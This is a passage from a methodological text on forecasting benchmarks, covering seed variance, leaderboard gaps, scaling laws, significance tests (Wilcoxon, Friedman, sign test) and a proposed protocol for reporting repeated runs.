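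The seed spread is about 0.06% of the point score, far less than the 1% to 3% typical of single cells on the electricity-transformer datasets. Averaging over 97 tasks explains much of the difference. If the tasks vary independently, an aggregate spread of 0.06% corresponds to about 0.6% on each task. Steinhauser also averages the weights of the last eight checkpoints of each run, which removes most of the variation between runs. A model released without this averaging may vary more between seeds.

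A standard deviation estimated from three runs is also very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the point score is 0.0002 to 0.003.

Numerical precision can change TinyCast's score more than the seed does. With the two optional inference steps switched off, the same weights score 0.7935 in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.7918 in 32-bit. The difference of 0.0017 is almost twice the range across the three seeds.

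All the paper's other comparisons between trained variants use single runs with seed 42. Some of the differences are no larger than the seed range, such as the 0.0008 change in point score from widening the encoder's convolutions. However, the seed range applies to the final recipe. The variants were larger models with shorter training, so their spread across seeds could be different.

### Seed spread and the gaps on GIFT-Eval

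Steinhauser took a snapshot of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard in mid-2026 and recalculated the scores of all models with up to 10 million parameters that forecast without fitting to the test series, had published results for each task and were declared to have no test data in their training. The gaps below use the unrounded differences.

| Model | Parameters | Point score | Gap to next model |
|---|---|---|---|
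| Reverso | 2.6 million | 0.711 | 0.0128 |
| TTM-R3 | 1.4 million | 0.724 | 0.0022 |
| FlowState | 9.1 million | 0.726 | 0.0001 |
| Reverso-Small | 550,000 | 0.726 | 0.0264 |
| Kairos | 9.9 million | 0.753 | 0.0039 |
| Toto 2.0, smallest | 4.1 million | 0.757 | 0.0032 |
| Reverso-Nano | 200,000 | 0.760 | 0.0140 |
| TinyCast | 146,505 | 0.774 | 0.1064 |
| YingLong | 7.3 million | 0.880 | – |

If every model had TinyCast's spread of 0.0005, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.0007. Gaps above about 0.0014 would be unlikely to come from the seed alone, and only the gap between FlowState and Reverso-Small is smaller than that. But if the true spread is 0.003, the top of the interval, the threshold rises to 0.008 and four of the eight gaps fall below it. The seed could therefore change the order of several neighbouring models, but probably not whether a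 model scores near 0.72 or near 0.76.

Forty entries on the full leaderboard have a better point score than TinyCast, including the seven above it in this table. If the best of them scored 0.65, adjacent entries would be only 0.003 apart on average.

Some of the top entries combine several models. Racine.ai reports that its system *RacineCast-1* would have ranked first on the leaderboard of 7 July 2026 by both point and quantile accuracy. The system takes a weighted average of public forecasts at each quantile, without training a model. More than half of the weight goes to a Toto 2.0 ensemble of ten models. As with ensembles over seeds, part of RacineCast-1's lead over a single checkpoint comes from averaging.

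### What the three seeds in ECHO measure

*ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for three seeds with pretrained forecasters, but only a small added module is retrained. The method corrects an existing model's forecasts in two ways. One module, with about 42,000 parameters, looks up similar past situations and shifts the forecast towards what happened next. The other learns from the model's recent errors.

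Zhang and colleagues pretrained the first module from scratch with each seed. They tested it with five forecasters (TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0 and Sundial) on six datasets, using 512 input steps and a horizon of 64. The standard deviation of MSE ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0036. It was below 1.4% of the mean in 29 of the 30 combinations and 1.9% in the other, Sundial on Exchange.

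ECHO lowered the MSE in all 90 combinations of forecaster, dataset and seed, usually by several times the spread. For Chronos-Bolt on ETTm1, the MSE fell from 0.311 to 0.273, with a spread of 0.004. The gain was closest to the spread for Sundial on ETTh1, where the MSE fell from 0.337 to 0.333, with a spread of 0.002.

This is good evidence that the correction doesn't depend on a lucky seed, but it doesn't show how much TimesFM or Chronos would change if they were pretrained again. The five forecasters have the same weights in every run, so most of each forecast is identical across seeds. The 90 improvements also aren't independent, because the three seeds share the same base forecasts and test data.

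### Input length without retraining

Testing a pretrained model at several input lengths requires only new forecasts from the same weights, while a model trained on each dataset needs a new training run for each length. Differences in the pretrained model's error between lengths therefore contain no noise from retraining, although another pretraining run might have changed how error varies with input length.

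Released models also have limits on input length. Toto 2.0 models were trained on windows of 4,096 steps, while TinyCast always reads 2,048, padding shorter series by repeating their first value. GIFT-Eval lets developers choose the length. The Toto 2.0 team used 4,096 steps there and 2,048 on BOOM, Datadog's own benchmark of computer-system measurements. The entry for TTM-R3 switches to versions with longer inputs on 66 of the 97 tasks and averages several of them, so its score reflects more than the 1.4 million parameters listed in the table.

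A fixed input length of 96 steps can severely disadvantage a pretrained model. Dai and colleagues compared TimesFM 2.5 with models trained separately on 23 GIFT-Eval tasks at a horizon of 96. The table gives the scaled absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast. The three rows for trained models are averages over two lengths of training history and three seeds.

| Model | 96 input steps | 512 input steps |
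|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1.041 | 0.886 |
| PatchTST | 0.914 | 0.858 |
| TimesFM 2.5, as released | 1.043 | 0.804 |
| TimesFM 2.5, fine-tuned | 0.826 | 0.749 |

With 96 input steps, the released TimesFM matches DLinear and does clearly worse than PatchTST, but with 512 it beats both. A model trained on the target series has already stored the series' daily and weekly patterns in its weights, whereas a frozen model has to infer them from the input. Fine-tuning provides some of the same information and shrinks the gap between the two input lengths from 0.240 to 0.077.

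### A scaling law for released checkpoints

Dai and colleagues also ran a much larger sweep. They applied 21 checkpoints with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters to the same 23 tasks, with inputs of 128 to 8,192 steps and horizons of mostly 48 to 720. After averaging over tasks, they had 1,070 points, to which they fitted

log R = 0.966 + 0.0429 · log H − 0.362 · log L − 0.00185 · log N · log L + 0.0222 · (log L)²

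Here R is the error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, N is the number of parameters in millions, and the logarithms are natural. Model size appears only in a product with input length, so a larger model helps more when the input is longer. The squared term makes the benefit of a longer input shrink and eventually reverse.

The next table gives the law's predictions at a horizon of 96.

| Input length | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
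|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.874 |
| 512 | 0.771 | 0.751 | 0.732 |
| 2,048 | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| 4,096 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 0.657 |
| 8,192 | 0.715 | 0.688 | 0.662 |

Input length matters far more than model size in this range. For a model with 100 million parameters, lengthening the input from 128 to 4,096 steps lowers the predicted error by 24%. Making the model ten times as large lowers it by 2% with 128 input steps and by 3.5% with 4,096.

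Setting the derivative with respect to log L to zero gives the length at which the predicted error is lowest:

L* = exp( (0.362 + 0.00185 · log N) / (2 · 0.0222) )

The best input length is about 3,800 steps for 10 million parameters and 4,600 for 1 billion, so each tenfold increase in size lengthens it by only 10%. Shi and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite for large models with limited data, but these checkpoints were trained on far more data.

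#### How well the law fits

The law fits averages well but individual points only roughly. Dai and colleagues compared its mean percentage error with those of two simpler formulas. For the last column, they refitted each formula without any Toto 2.0 data.

| Formula | All 1,070 points | 111 public GIFT-Eval points | 150 Toto 2.0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 14.8% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Input length and horizon only | 10.0% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
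| Full law, with model size | 10.1% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

Leaving out model size hardly changes the fit, and the intervals for the difference include zero. The error of about 10% per point is also larger than the predicted effect of a hundredfold increase in size, so the law can't be used to determine which of two similar checkpoints will do better.

The best evidence for a size effect comes from the Toto 2.0 family. When Dai and colleagues averaged over the five horizons, the law's predictions of the five models' errors were off by an average of 1.1% with 2,048 input steps and 1.5% with 4,096. If the law's slope is right, a flat line through the middle of each curve would be off by about 3%. The predictions are better than one might expect, given that the slope in this test came from just seven checkpoints in three other families.

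Direct comparisons support the claim that very long inputs stop helping. On 12 tasks and eight checkpoints with enough history at every length, doubling the input from 1,024 to 2,048 steps lowered the error by 3.5%, and the next doubling lowered it by 1.3%. Beyond 4,096 steps, the error rose slightly. The exact position of the minimum is less certain, because a formula in which the error levels off instead of rising fits almost as well as one with a minimum (11.9% against 11.8% on held-out datasets).

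### Size in the Toto 2.0 family

The Toto 2.0 family has the most model sizes built with nearly the same recipe. The ranks below are average positions by CRPS among the models on each benchmark, so lower is better.

| Model | Layers | Training data points | Rank on BOOM | Rank on GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4 | 3.40 trillion | 7.17 | – |
| 22 million | 6 | 3.40 trillion | 5.53 | 26.8 |
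| 313 million | 24 | 5.04 trillion | 4.26 | 21.4 |
| 1 billion | 36 | 5.04 trillion | 3.96 | 21.1 |
| 2.5 billion | 48 | 5.04 trillion | 3.88 | 20.3 |

*Toto 2.0* presents this as evidence that making a forecaster larger reliably makes it better, and the ranks improve with each increase in size. The largest improvement on GIFT-Eval is from 22 million to 313 million parameters, but the larger model was also trained on 48% more data and for 50% more steps. The paper reports that the two small models had stopped improving by the end of their shorter training, so size probably explains much of this improvement.

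The three largest models were trained on the same data for the same number of steps, so they allow a cleaner comparison of size. Among them, an eightfold increase in parameters improves the GIFT-Eval rank by 1.1 places. The order partly reverses on the TIME benchmark, where the model with 313 million parameters beats the one with 1 billion on both average ranks. With only one released checkpoint per size, nobody can tell whether the reversal comes from the pretraining seed or a real difference between the sizes.

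### Why families of checkpoints don't isolate size

Data and training differ much more between families. Reverso, with 2.6 million parameters, has a point score of 0.711 on GIFT-Eval, while YingLong, with almost three times as many parameters, scores 0.880. Developers choose different training series, architectures and amounts of training. Some also train on data that overlap with the test sets. Steinhauser excluded four small models because their developers had declared such leakage.

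In the TinyCast experiments, doubling the training samples from 50 to 100 million improved the point score by 0.037, and raising the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 improved it by 0.040. Adding 41% more parameters improved it by only 0.002. These are single runs on different early versions of the model, but they suggest that if two released checkpoints differ in both size and training budget, the budget could easily account for most of the gap in their scores.

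Models with the same name may differ in more than size. Dai and colleagues treat three Moirai checkpoints as one family when they estimate the effect of size, but the small one is version 1.0 and the other two are version 1.1. On an older version of the *BOOM leaderboard*, Moirai 1.1 base has a scaled absolute error of 0.710 and Moirai 1.1 large has 0.720, although the large model has more than three times as many parameters. Isolating the effect of size would require the same data and training at every size, with several pretraining seeds for each.

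### Intervals that resample tasks

Researchers with only one run per model can still compute a bootstrap interval for its score by resampling tasks. Steinhauser resamples the 97 tasks 20,000 times and recalculates the difference between two models' scores each time.

Resampling tasks treats them as independent, but several often come from the same series at different horizons. Steinhauser therefore also resamples the 28 datasets, keeping all tasks from a dataset together. In the paper's comparisons of model variants, this makes the typical interval 1.4 times as wide. It can also change the conclusion. Reverso-Nano leads TinyCast by 0.0140 on the point score, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.025 when resampling tasks, but from −0.002 to 0.028, which includes zero, when resampling datasets.

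One of TinyCast's inference settings shows why the datasets matter. This optional step shortens certain inputs before forecasting and improves the point score by 0.012, more than ten times the range of the three pretraining seeds. It affects only two of the 97 tasks, both from the same dataset, so it must cut their errors roughly in half. A random draw of 28 datasets misses that dataset 36% of the time, and the improvement is then zero.

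Both kinds of interval estimate whether a lead would hold on similar tasks. They are like the block bootstrap over test windows, but at the level of whole datasets. Every repetition uses the same two sets of weights, so neither kind includes the variation from pretraining the models again.

For Reverso-Nano and TinyCast, this omission probably matters little, because the choice of benchmark tasks adds much more uncertainty than the seed. The interval over datasets implies a standard error of about 0.0078. Adding a seed spread of 0.0005 for each model hardly changes that error, and even a spread of 0.003 for each would widen the interval by only 14%.

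The seed matters more when two versions of one model behave alike on most tasks, because the interval over tasks is then narrower. Steinhauser retrained TinyCast without its period detector and compared this single run with each of the three normal runs:

| Normal run | Improvement from the detector | 95% interval over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | 0.0076 | 0.0002 to 0.0157 |
| Seed 43 | 0.0069 | −0.0010 to 0.0151 |
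| Seed 44 | 0.0067 | −0.0016 to 0.0156 |

The detector's benefit would count as significant at the 5% level with seed 42 alone, but not with either of the other two seeds alone. The average improvement of 0.0071 is about eight times the range across the three seeds, so the detector very likely helps on these 97 tasks. It is less certain that it would help on a different set of tasks.

Dai and colleagues resampled the 15 datasets behind their 23 tasks and got an interval of 0.0009 to 0.0032 for the scaling-law coefficient that links model size and input length. They used the same 21 checkpoints in every repetition, so this interval also leaves out how much the coefficient would change if the same models were pretrained again.

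## How to report seeds and sweeps so that a conclusion holds

Readers can judge how much of a model's lead could be noise only if a paper reports more than one number per model. Many papers do this only for their own model, as with OrangeTree, or copy competitors' scores from earlier work, as with MARO. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) describe a field stuck in a loop, where new architectures are reported as the best and soon dismissed in favor of newer ones. They argue that these comparisons overlook basic design choices and so can't explain why one model beats another.

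### A significance test with an unclear unit

When a paper reports a significance test, readers need to know what the test treated as an observation. In *TimeFilter*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a network that filters out irrelevant links between patches of different series, and compare it with 11 other models using 96 input steps. They report a p-value of 4.66 × 10⁻¹⁰ from a Wilcoxon test against the second-best model, Leddam, but don't say what they paired.

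The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks paired differences by absolute size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. If two models are equally good, each difference is equally likely to have either sign, so the probability that all n differences favour the same model is 2/2ⁿ. For 32 pairs that is 2⁻³¹, or 4.66 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches the reported value. The comparison covers eight datasets at four horizons, so the pairs were almost certainly these 32 combinations, with TimeFilter ahead in all of them. The measure was probably MSE, because Leddam has the lower MAE on ETTh2 at a horizon of 192 (0.389 against 0.392).

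A test like this does not account for the spread between seeds. On Weather, TimeFilter's MSE over three runs is 0.239 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and Leddam's is 0.242 with a standard deviation of 0.009. The gap of 0.003 is half its standard error. On Traffic the gap is 0.060, about ten standard errors. Hu and colleagues still report the same 99% confidence for both datasets and the six others.

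TimeFilter reports two scores for its full model on ETTh1 with 96 input steps: 0.420 in the main results and 0.426 in the experiments that compare it with altered versions. The difference is about as large as the spread across seeds, but it is more than half of TimeFilter's lead over Leddam on that dataset. Separate runs could easily explain the difference, and a list of individual runs would show whether they do.

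### A protocol

The following steps would let readers check a claim that one forecaster is better than another.

1. State the claim before training. It should name the models, datasets, horizons, error measure and range of input lengths, and the smallest difference that would matter to a user. "A has a lower MSE than PatchTST on hourly electricity data when each can use up to 720 steps" is a claim that an experiment can contradict. "A is state of the art" is too vague for that.

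2. Give every model the same search budget, including the older ones. Publish the candidate values, the number of trials and the rule for stopping weak trials early. If a linear model has only five possible settings, try all five.

3. Select settings on validation data, and score all input lengths on identical targets. Decide at this stage what counts as a failed run, for example one whose validation error is higher than that of a seasonal naive forecast.

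4. Rerun each selected configuration on new seeds, with the same number for every model. The number depends on the ratio of the seed spread to the smallest difference that matters. Fix it in advance, because adding seeds until a result becomes significant produces too many false positives.

5. Publish every run as one row in a file, with its model, dataset, horizon, settings, seed, hardware, numerical precision, validation error and test error. Readers can then calculate any mean, spread or test they like. It also helps to save the error on each test window. For ETTh1 at a horizon of 720, that is 2,161 numbers per run, whereas the forecasts themselves hold 10.9 million.

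6. Plot error against input length and against model size for all models, with a band for the variation between seeds. The caption has to define the band. With five seeds, a band of one standard error is less than half as wide as a band of one standard deviation, so the same results can look much more certain.

7. Give the range of settings over which the order holds. If A leads from 336 steps upwards and B leads below that, the range is part of the result.

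8. Report how many runs started and how many failed, and give the mean both with and without the failures. In the three-seed study on 14 datasets, readers can only spot TimeMixer's failure on Exchange because Brigato and colleagues printed the mean next to the best run.

A plot against model size also needs a definition of size. The code audit in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* found that published parameter counts differed from counts from the official code by a factor of up to 289. FITS has a smaller discrepancy because its weights are complex numbers, each of which can be counted as one parameter or two. With 96 input steps and a horizon of 96, one paper lists 840 parameters and the code has 1,680.

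### What the protocol costs

Suppose a group compares five models on seven datasets at four horizons, which makes 140 combinations. The next table gives the number of training runs this comparison needs under four designs.

| Design | Runs per model and cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid: 5 input lengths, 4 sizes, 5 seeds | 100 | 14,000 |
| 20 search trials, then 10 new seeds | 30 | 4,200 |
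| The same, plus separate sweeps over length and size | 65 | 9,100 |
| 20 search trials per dataset, then 10 new seeds per cell | 15 on average | 2,100 |

If an average run takes ten minutes, the full grid needs 2,333 GPU-hours and the search with ten new seeds needs 700. On four graphics cards, the grid would take 24 days and the search about a week.

The full grid takes 14,000 runs. If the learning rate has to be tuned for each input length and model size, trying three rates once at every point of the grid adds another 8,400 runs.

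The 4,200-run design can show which model is better when each uses the settings its search found, but not how a model's error changes with input length or model size, or whether the same model would still be better for a user with only 96 steps of history. The search trials are a poor substitute for a sweep because they change several settings at once and concentrate on promising settings.

The third design adds those curves by varying the input length at the selected model size and the model size at the selected input length. This adds seven configurations, each run with five seeds. The design still misses combinations where both differ from the selected values, such as a small network with a long input when the search chose a large network with a short one.

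Searching once per dataset and using the same settings at all four horizons takes the fewest training runs. Brigato and colleagues probably did something similar, since their preprint reports just over 3,500 networks for five main models and 14 datasets. A 40-trial search for each model and dataset would take 2,800 runs, and three final seeds at each horizon would add 840, for a total of 3,640. A separate search for every horizon would take 11,200 runs before the final seeds. The risk of sharing settings is that the best input length may differ between horizons.

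Linear baselines need even less compute. DLinear's two layers add up to a single matrix, as *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* explains, so they can represent the same forecasts as one linear layer. Solving the least-squares equations fits such a layer directly, with no seed to vary. In the 4,200-run design, replacing one of the five models with a least-squares baseline at five input lengths means 140 quick fits instead of 840 training runs.

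### A specimen report

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. They show what a report could contain for one hourly dataset at a horizon of 336.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B | Linear, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 trials | 20 trials | all 5 lengths |
| Selected input length | 512 | 336 | 720 |
| Parameters | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | 242,256 |
| Runs started | 10 | 10 | 1 |
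| Runs failed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean MSE, all runs | 0.420 | 0.469 | 0.431 |
| Mean MSE without failed runs | 0.420 | 0.424 | 0.431 |
| Seed spread without failed runs | 0.006 | 0.006 | none |
| Worst run | 0.429 | 0.874 | 0.431 |

Among the successful runs, A leads B by 0.004 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.010), so these runs don't establish which is better when training succeeds. B failed in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%, so the report shouldn't present 10% as a reliable estimate.

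The second table gives the sweep over input length, with five seeds at each point. A positive difference means A has the lower error.

| Invented mean MSE | L = 96 | L = 192 | L = 336 | L = 512 | L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.426 | 0.420 | 0.422 |
| Model B | 0.436 | 0.430 | 0.424 | 0.425 | 0.430 |
| B minus A | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.002 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval | −0.025 to −0.007 | −0.016 to 0.002 | −0.011 to 0.007 | −0.004 to 0.014 | −0.001 to 0.017 |

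The lines for A and B cross between input lengths of 336 and 512 steps, but only the difference at 96 steps is clear. It remains clear after widening the intervals to ±0.013 to allow for five comparisons. It would be fair to conclude that B forecasts this dataset better with 96 input steps, and that five seeds are too few to tell which model is better with longer inputs. Showing that A becomes better at 512 steps would need more runs.

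### From single cells to an overall claim

Most papers make general claims about a model, so they have to combine the cells. Averaging the errors lets a few datasets dominate. In Brigato and colleagues' preprint, iTransformer has an average MSE of 0.57 over 14 datasets, against 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. Without the MotorImagery dataset of brain recordings, all four averages lie between 0.48 and 0.51.

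The choice of horizons can also change which model comes first. On six of the datasets, Brigato and colleagues compared the same four models while leaving out one horizon at a time. TimeXer came first when they left out 96 or 192, DLinear when they left out 336, and iTransformer when they left out 720. DLinear's win owes much to the Exchange dataset, where its MSE is 2.21 at a horizon of 336, far worse than that of the other three, but 0.57 at 720, where the others score 1.46 or more. Researchers can leave out each dataset and horizon in turn without any extra training, and report whether the leader changes.

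#### The Friedman test

Ranks prevent one dataset with large errors from dominating. For each of N datasets, the Friedman test ranks k models from 1 (best) to k and then averages each model's ranks. If all models are equally good, every average should be close to (k + 1)/2. With R_j as the average rank of model j, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [ Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4 ]

and large values are evidence of a difference somewhere among the models.

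Brigato and colleagues demonstrate the test with iPatch, a model they built by combining ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST, as a typical paper would. iPatch has the best average rank and the second-best average MSE across 14 datasets, so it could appear to be the new best model.

| Model | Sum of ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| iPatch | 43 | 3.07 |
| TimeXer | 48 | 3.43 |
| PatchTST | 49 | 3.50 |
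| TimeMixer | 50 | 3.57 |
| DLinear | 52 | 3.71 |
| iTransformer | 52 | 3.71 |

With N = 14 and k = 6, the factor in front is 12 · 14/42 = 4, and k(k + 1)²/4 is 73.5. The squares of the rank sums add up to 14,462. Dividing by 14² gives Σ R_j² = 73.786, so

χ² = 4 · (73.786 − 73.5) = 1.14

The calculation needs the exact rank sums, because the rounded averages give 0.85. Under the usual approximation, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.95. If all six models were equally good, their average ranks would differ at least this much 95% of the time. iPatch's first place is therefore no evidence that it is better than the rest.

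The result also doesn't prove that the models are equal. With 14 datasets and six models, two average ranks must differ by about 2.0 to be significantly different under the Nemenyi test, a common follow-up that compares all pairs. The largest difference here is 0.64. Ranks also hide the size of the errors. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's MSE is less than half of TimeXer's, but the two models are only a few places apart in the ranking.

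#### The sign test

The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each has the lower error. If they are equally good, each wins a dataset with a probability of one half. For w wins out of N, with w above N/2, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 · Σ C(N, i) / 2^N

where the sum runs from i = w to N and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i datasets from N.

iPatch beats iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets. The numbers of ways to win 11, 12, 13 and 14 datasets are 364, 91, 14 and 1, which add up to 470. The p-value is therefore 2 · 470/16,384 = 0.057. Brigato and colleagues report it as 0.05 and call the difference significant, but the exact two-sided value is just above the usual threshold. A one-sided test would give 0.029, but researchers have to choose that test before seeing which model wins.

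Brigato and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of the six models. If the pairs were independent and all models equally good, at least one pair would show a result as lopsided as iPatch's against iTransformer 59% of the time. This figure is rough because the pairs share models. The simplest correction (Bonferroni's) divides the 5% threshold by 15, which gives 0.0033, and iPatch would have needed 13 wins to meet it. But iPatch was meant as an upgrade of iTransformer. If Brigato and colleagues had named that pair in advance as their only comparison, it would need no correction, and the evidence would be borderline.

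Several of the wins are also narrow. On ETTh2 the mean MSEs are 0.3779 and 0.3784, and on AustraliaRainfall they are 0.8489 and 0.8493. Comparing the best of the three runs instead of the mean reverses the result on ETTh2, which leaves 10 wins and a p-value of 0.18. With every run available, a researcher could repeatedly draw a random set of runs for each model, recount the wins and report how much the count varies.

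A model can win on most datasets and still have a higher error on average. Nine of iPatch's 11 wins are by less than 3%, while its three losses are by 5%, 12% and 26%. Using the geometric mean of the 14 error ratios, iPatch's error is about 0.8% higher than iTransformer's. A Wilcoxon test on the logarithms of these ratios, which accounts for the size of the gaps, gives a p-value of roughly 0.35. The 11 wins may support a claim that iPatch is slightly better than iTransformer more often than not, but not that it generally has a lower error.

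The sign test also misses many real differences. With 14 datasets, a model must win on at least 12 to reach significance at the 5% level. A model with a true 75% chance of winning on each dataset does so only 28% of the time. A non-significant result from so few datasets therefore doesn't settle whether one model is better.

#### Related datasets

The sign test treats datasets as independent, but ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the same electrical transformer, as do ETTh2 and ETTm2. Brigato and colleagues measured how much of each dataset's variance lies along the single direction that its channels share most. The share is nearly the same within each pair, at 34.4% for ETTh1 and 34.6% for ETTm1, and 43.1% for both ETTh2 and ETTm2. A model that suits one dataset of a pair will often suit the other.

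iPatch beats iTransformer on all four. The p-value depends on how many separate results these wins represent:

| Treatment of the ETT sets | iPatch against iTransformer | TimeFilter against Leddam |
|---|---|---|
| Four datasets | 11 of 14 wins, p = 0.057 | 8 of 8 wins, p = 0.008 |
| Two electrical transformers | 9 of 12 wins, p = 0.15 | 6 of 6 wins, p = 0.031 |
| One source | 8 of 11 wins, p = 0.23 | 5 of 5 wins, p = 0.063 |

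The last column shows the *TimeFilter* result using each dataset's average over the four horizons. TimeFilter still wins everywhere, but its p-value rises from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 32 cells to 0.063 with five sources. (The sign test and the Wilcoxon test give the same p-value when all differences have the same sign.) The four horizons of a dataset share training data and have overlapping test periods, so they aren't independent results either. Hu and colleagues' evidence that TimeFilter improves on Leddam is stronger than these five wins suggest, because some of the gaps are large compared with the seed spread, as on Traffic. But those gaps are evidence about particular datasets, and five sources are very few for a claim about forecasting in general.

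Treating the ETT sets as one source seems safest for such a claim, since the data from the two electrical transformers are similar and cover the same two years. Researchers should decide this before they see the scores, because merging datasets can also make a model look better. The iTransformer paper averaged the four ETT sets, citing their similarity, and also averaged over the horizons. According to Brigato and colleagues, this raised iTransformer's share of wins on MSE from 33.3% to 71.4%.

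#### Choosing the datasets

A test can't correct for a biased choice of datasets. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on subsets of 13 datasets. Six of the methods ranked first on at least one subset of four datasets, and ten ranked in the top three on at least one. There are 715 such subsets, so a researcher has many chances to pick a favourable one, even by accident. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of misidentifying the best method by about 40%. Additional datasets help most when they come from new sources, so adding hospital admissions to a benchmark that already has ETTh2 helps much more than adding ETTm2.

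### Whether small groups can afford this

Thousands of runs are out of reach for some small groups, especially with large networks on Traffic or Electricity, and they may object that the protocol would leave benchmark research to organisations with large computing budgets. But much of the computation is needed only to support broad claims. Comparing two models on three datasets at two horizons, with 20 trials and ten new seeds each, takes 360 runs. At ten minutes per run, one graphics card finishes in two and a half days. A well-supported result on three datasets is more useful to readers than 28 cells of differences that nobody can distinguish from noise.

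Sharing runs would reduce the computation further. If one group has published all its runs for the older models, the next group only has to do the search and reruns for its own model, which takes 840 runs on 28 cells instead of 4,200. The second group has to use the same data splits, search budget and code, and should repeat a few of the old runs to check that its hardware and software give similar scores.

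Pretrained forecasters are often too expensive to train twice. Developers can still repeat the pretraining of a small version, as Steinhauser did with TinyCast, and state that the large model's score comes from one run. A single run is evidence about the weights that users will download, but it is weak evidence that one training recipe is better than another.

### Whether a small difference matters

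A more basic objection is that extra seeds only measure the wrong thing more precisely. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has truly improved when a model lowers MSE by 0.003. With a seed spread of 0.006, about 63 runs of each model would reliably detect that difference. But suppose the MSE falls from 0.420 to 0.417 on a temperature series with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The typical error, the square root of the MSE, then falls from 6.48 to 6.46 degrees, which would change hardly anyone's decision.

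Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose judging forecasts by how closely they match the observed values, whether they preserve structure such as trend and seasonality, and how useful they are for a decision. They point out that investors use moving averages to follow trends, even though these don't minimise forecast error. They also recommend looking at individual test windows. For several models on ETTm2, they plot the windows with the highest and lowest errors and one near the mean, which shows differences between windows that an average can hide.

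Their paper argues for a change of aims but doesn't test whether models with lower MSE lead to worse decisions. It's easy to construct a case where one does. Suppose each unit of underestimated demand costs an electricity company five times as much as each unit of overestimated demand. A model that is slightly more accurate than another on ordinary days but too low at the peaks could have the lower MSE and still cost the company more.

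This is a good reason to choose a better measure, but repeated runs are still necessary. The company's cost also changes with the seed, perhaps more than MSE does, because a few peak hours may determine most of it. Judging whether a forecast preserves the trend also requires knowing whether another run of the same model would preserve it. The per-window errors from the protocol show where each model fails and whether it fails there with every seed.

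Stating the smallest useful difference in advance also answers part of the objection. Suppose a group decides that a difference in MSE below 0.010 wouldn't matter to its users, and then measures a lead of 0.003 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.005. The lead is real but too small to matter, so the group can recommend whichever model is cheaper to run or needs less history.
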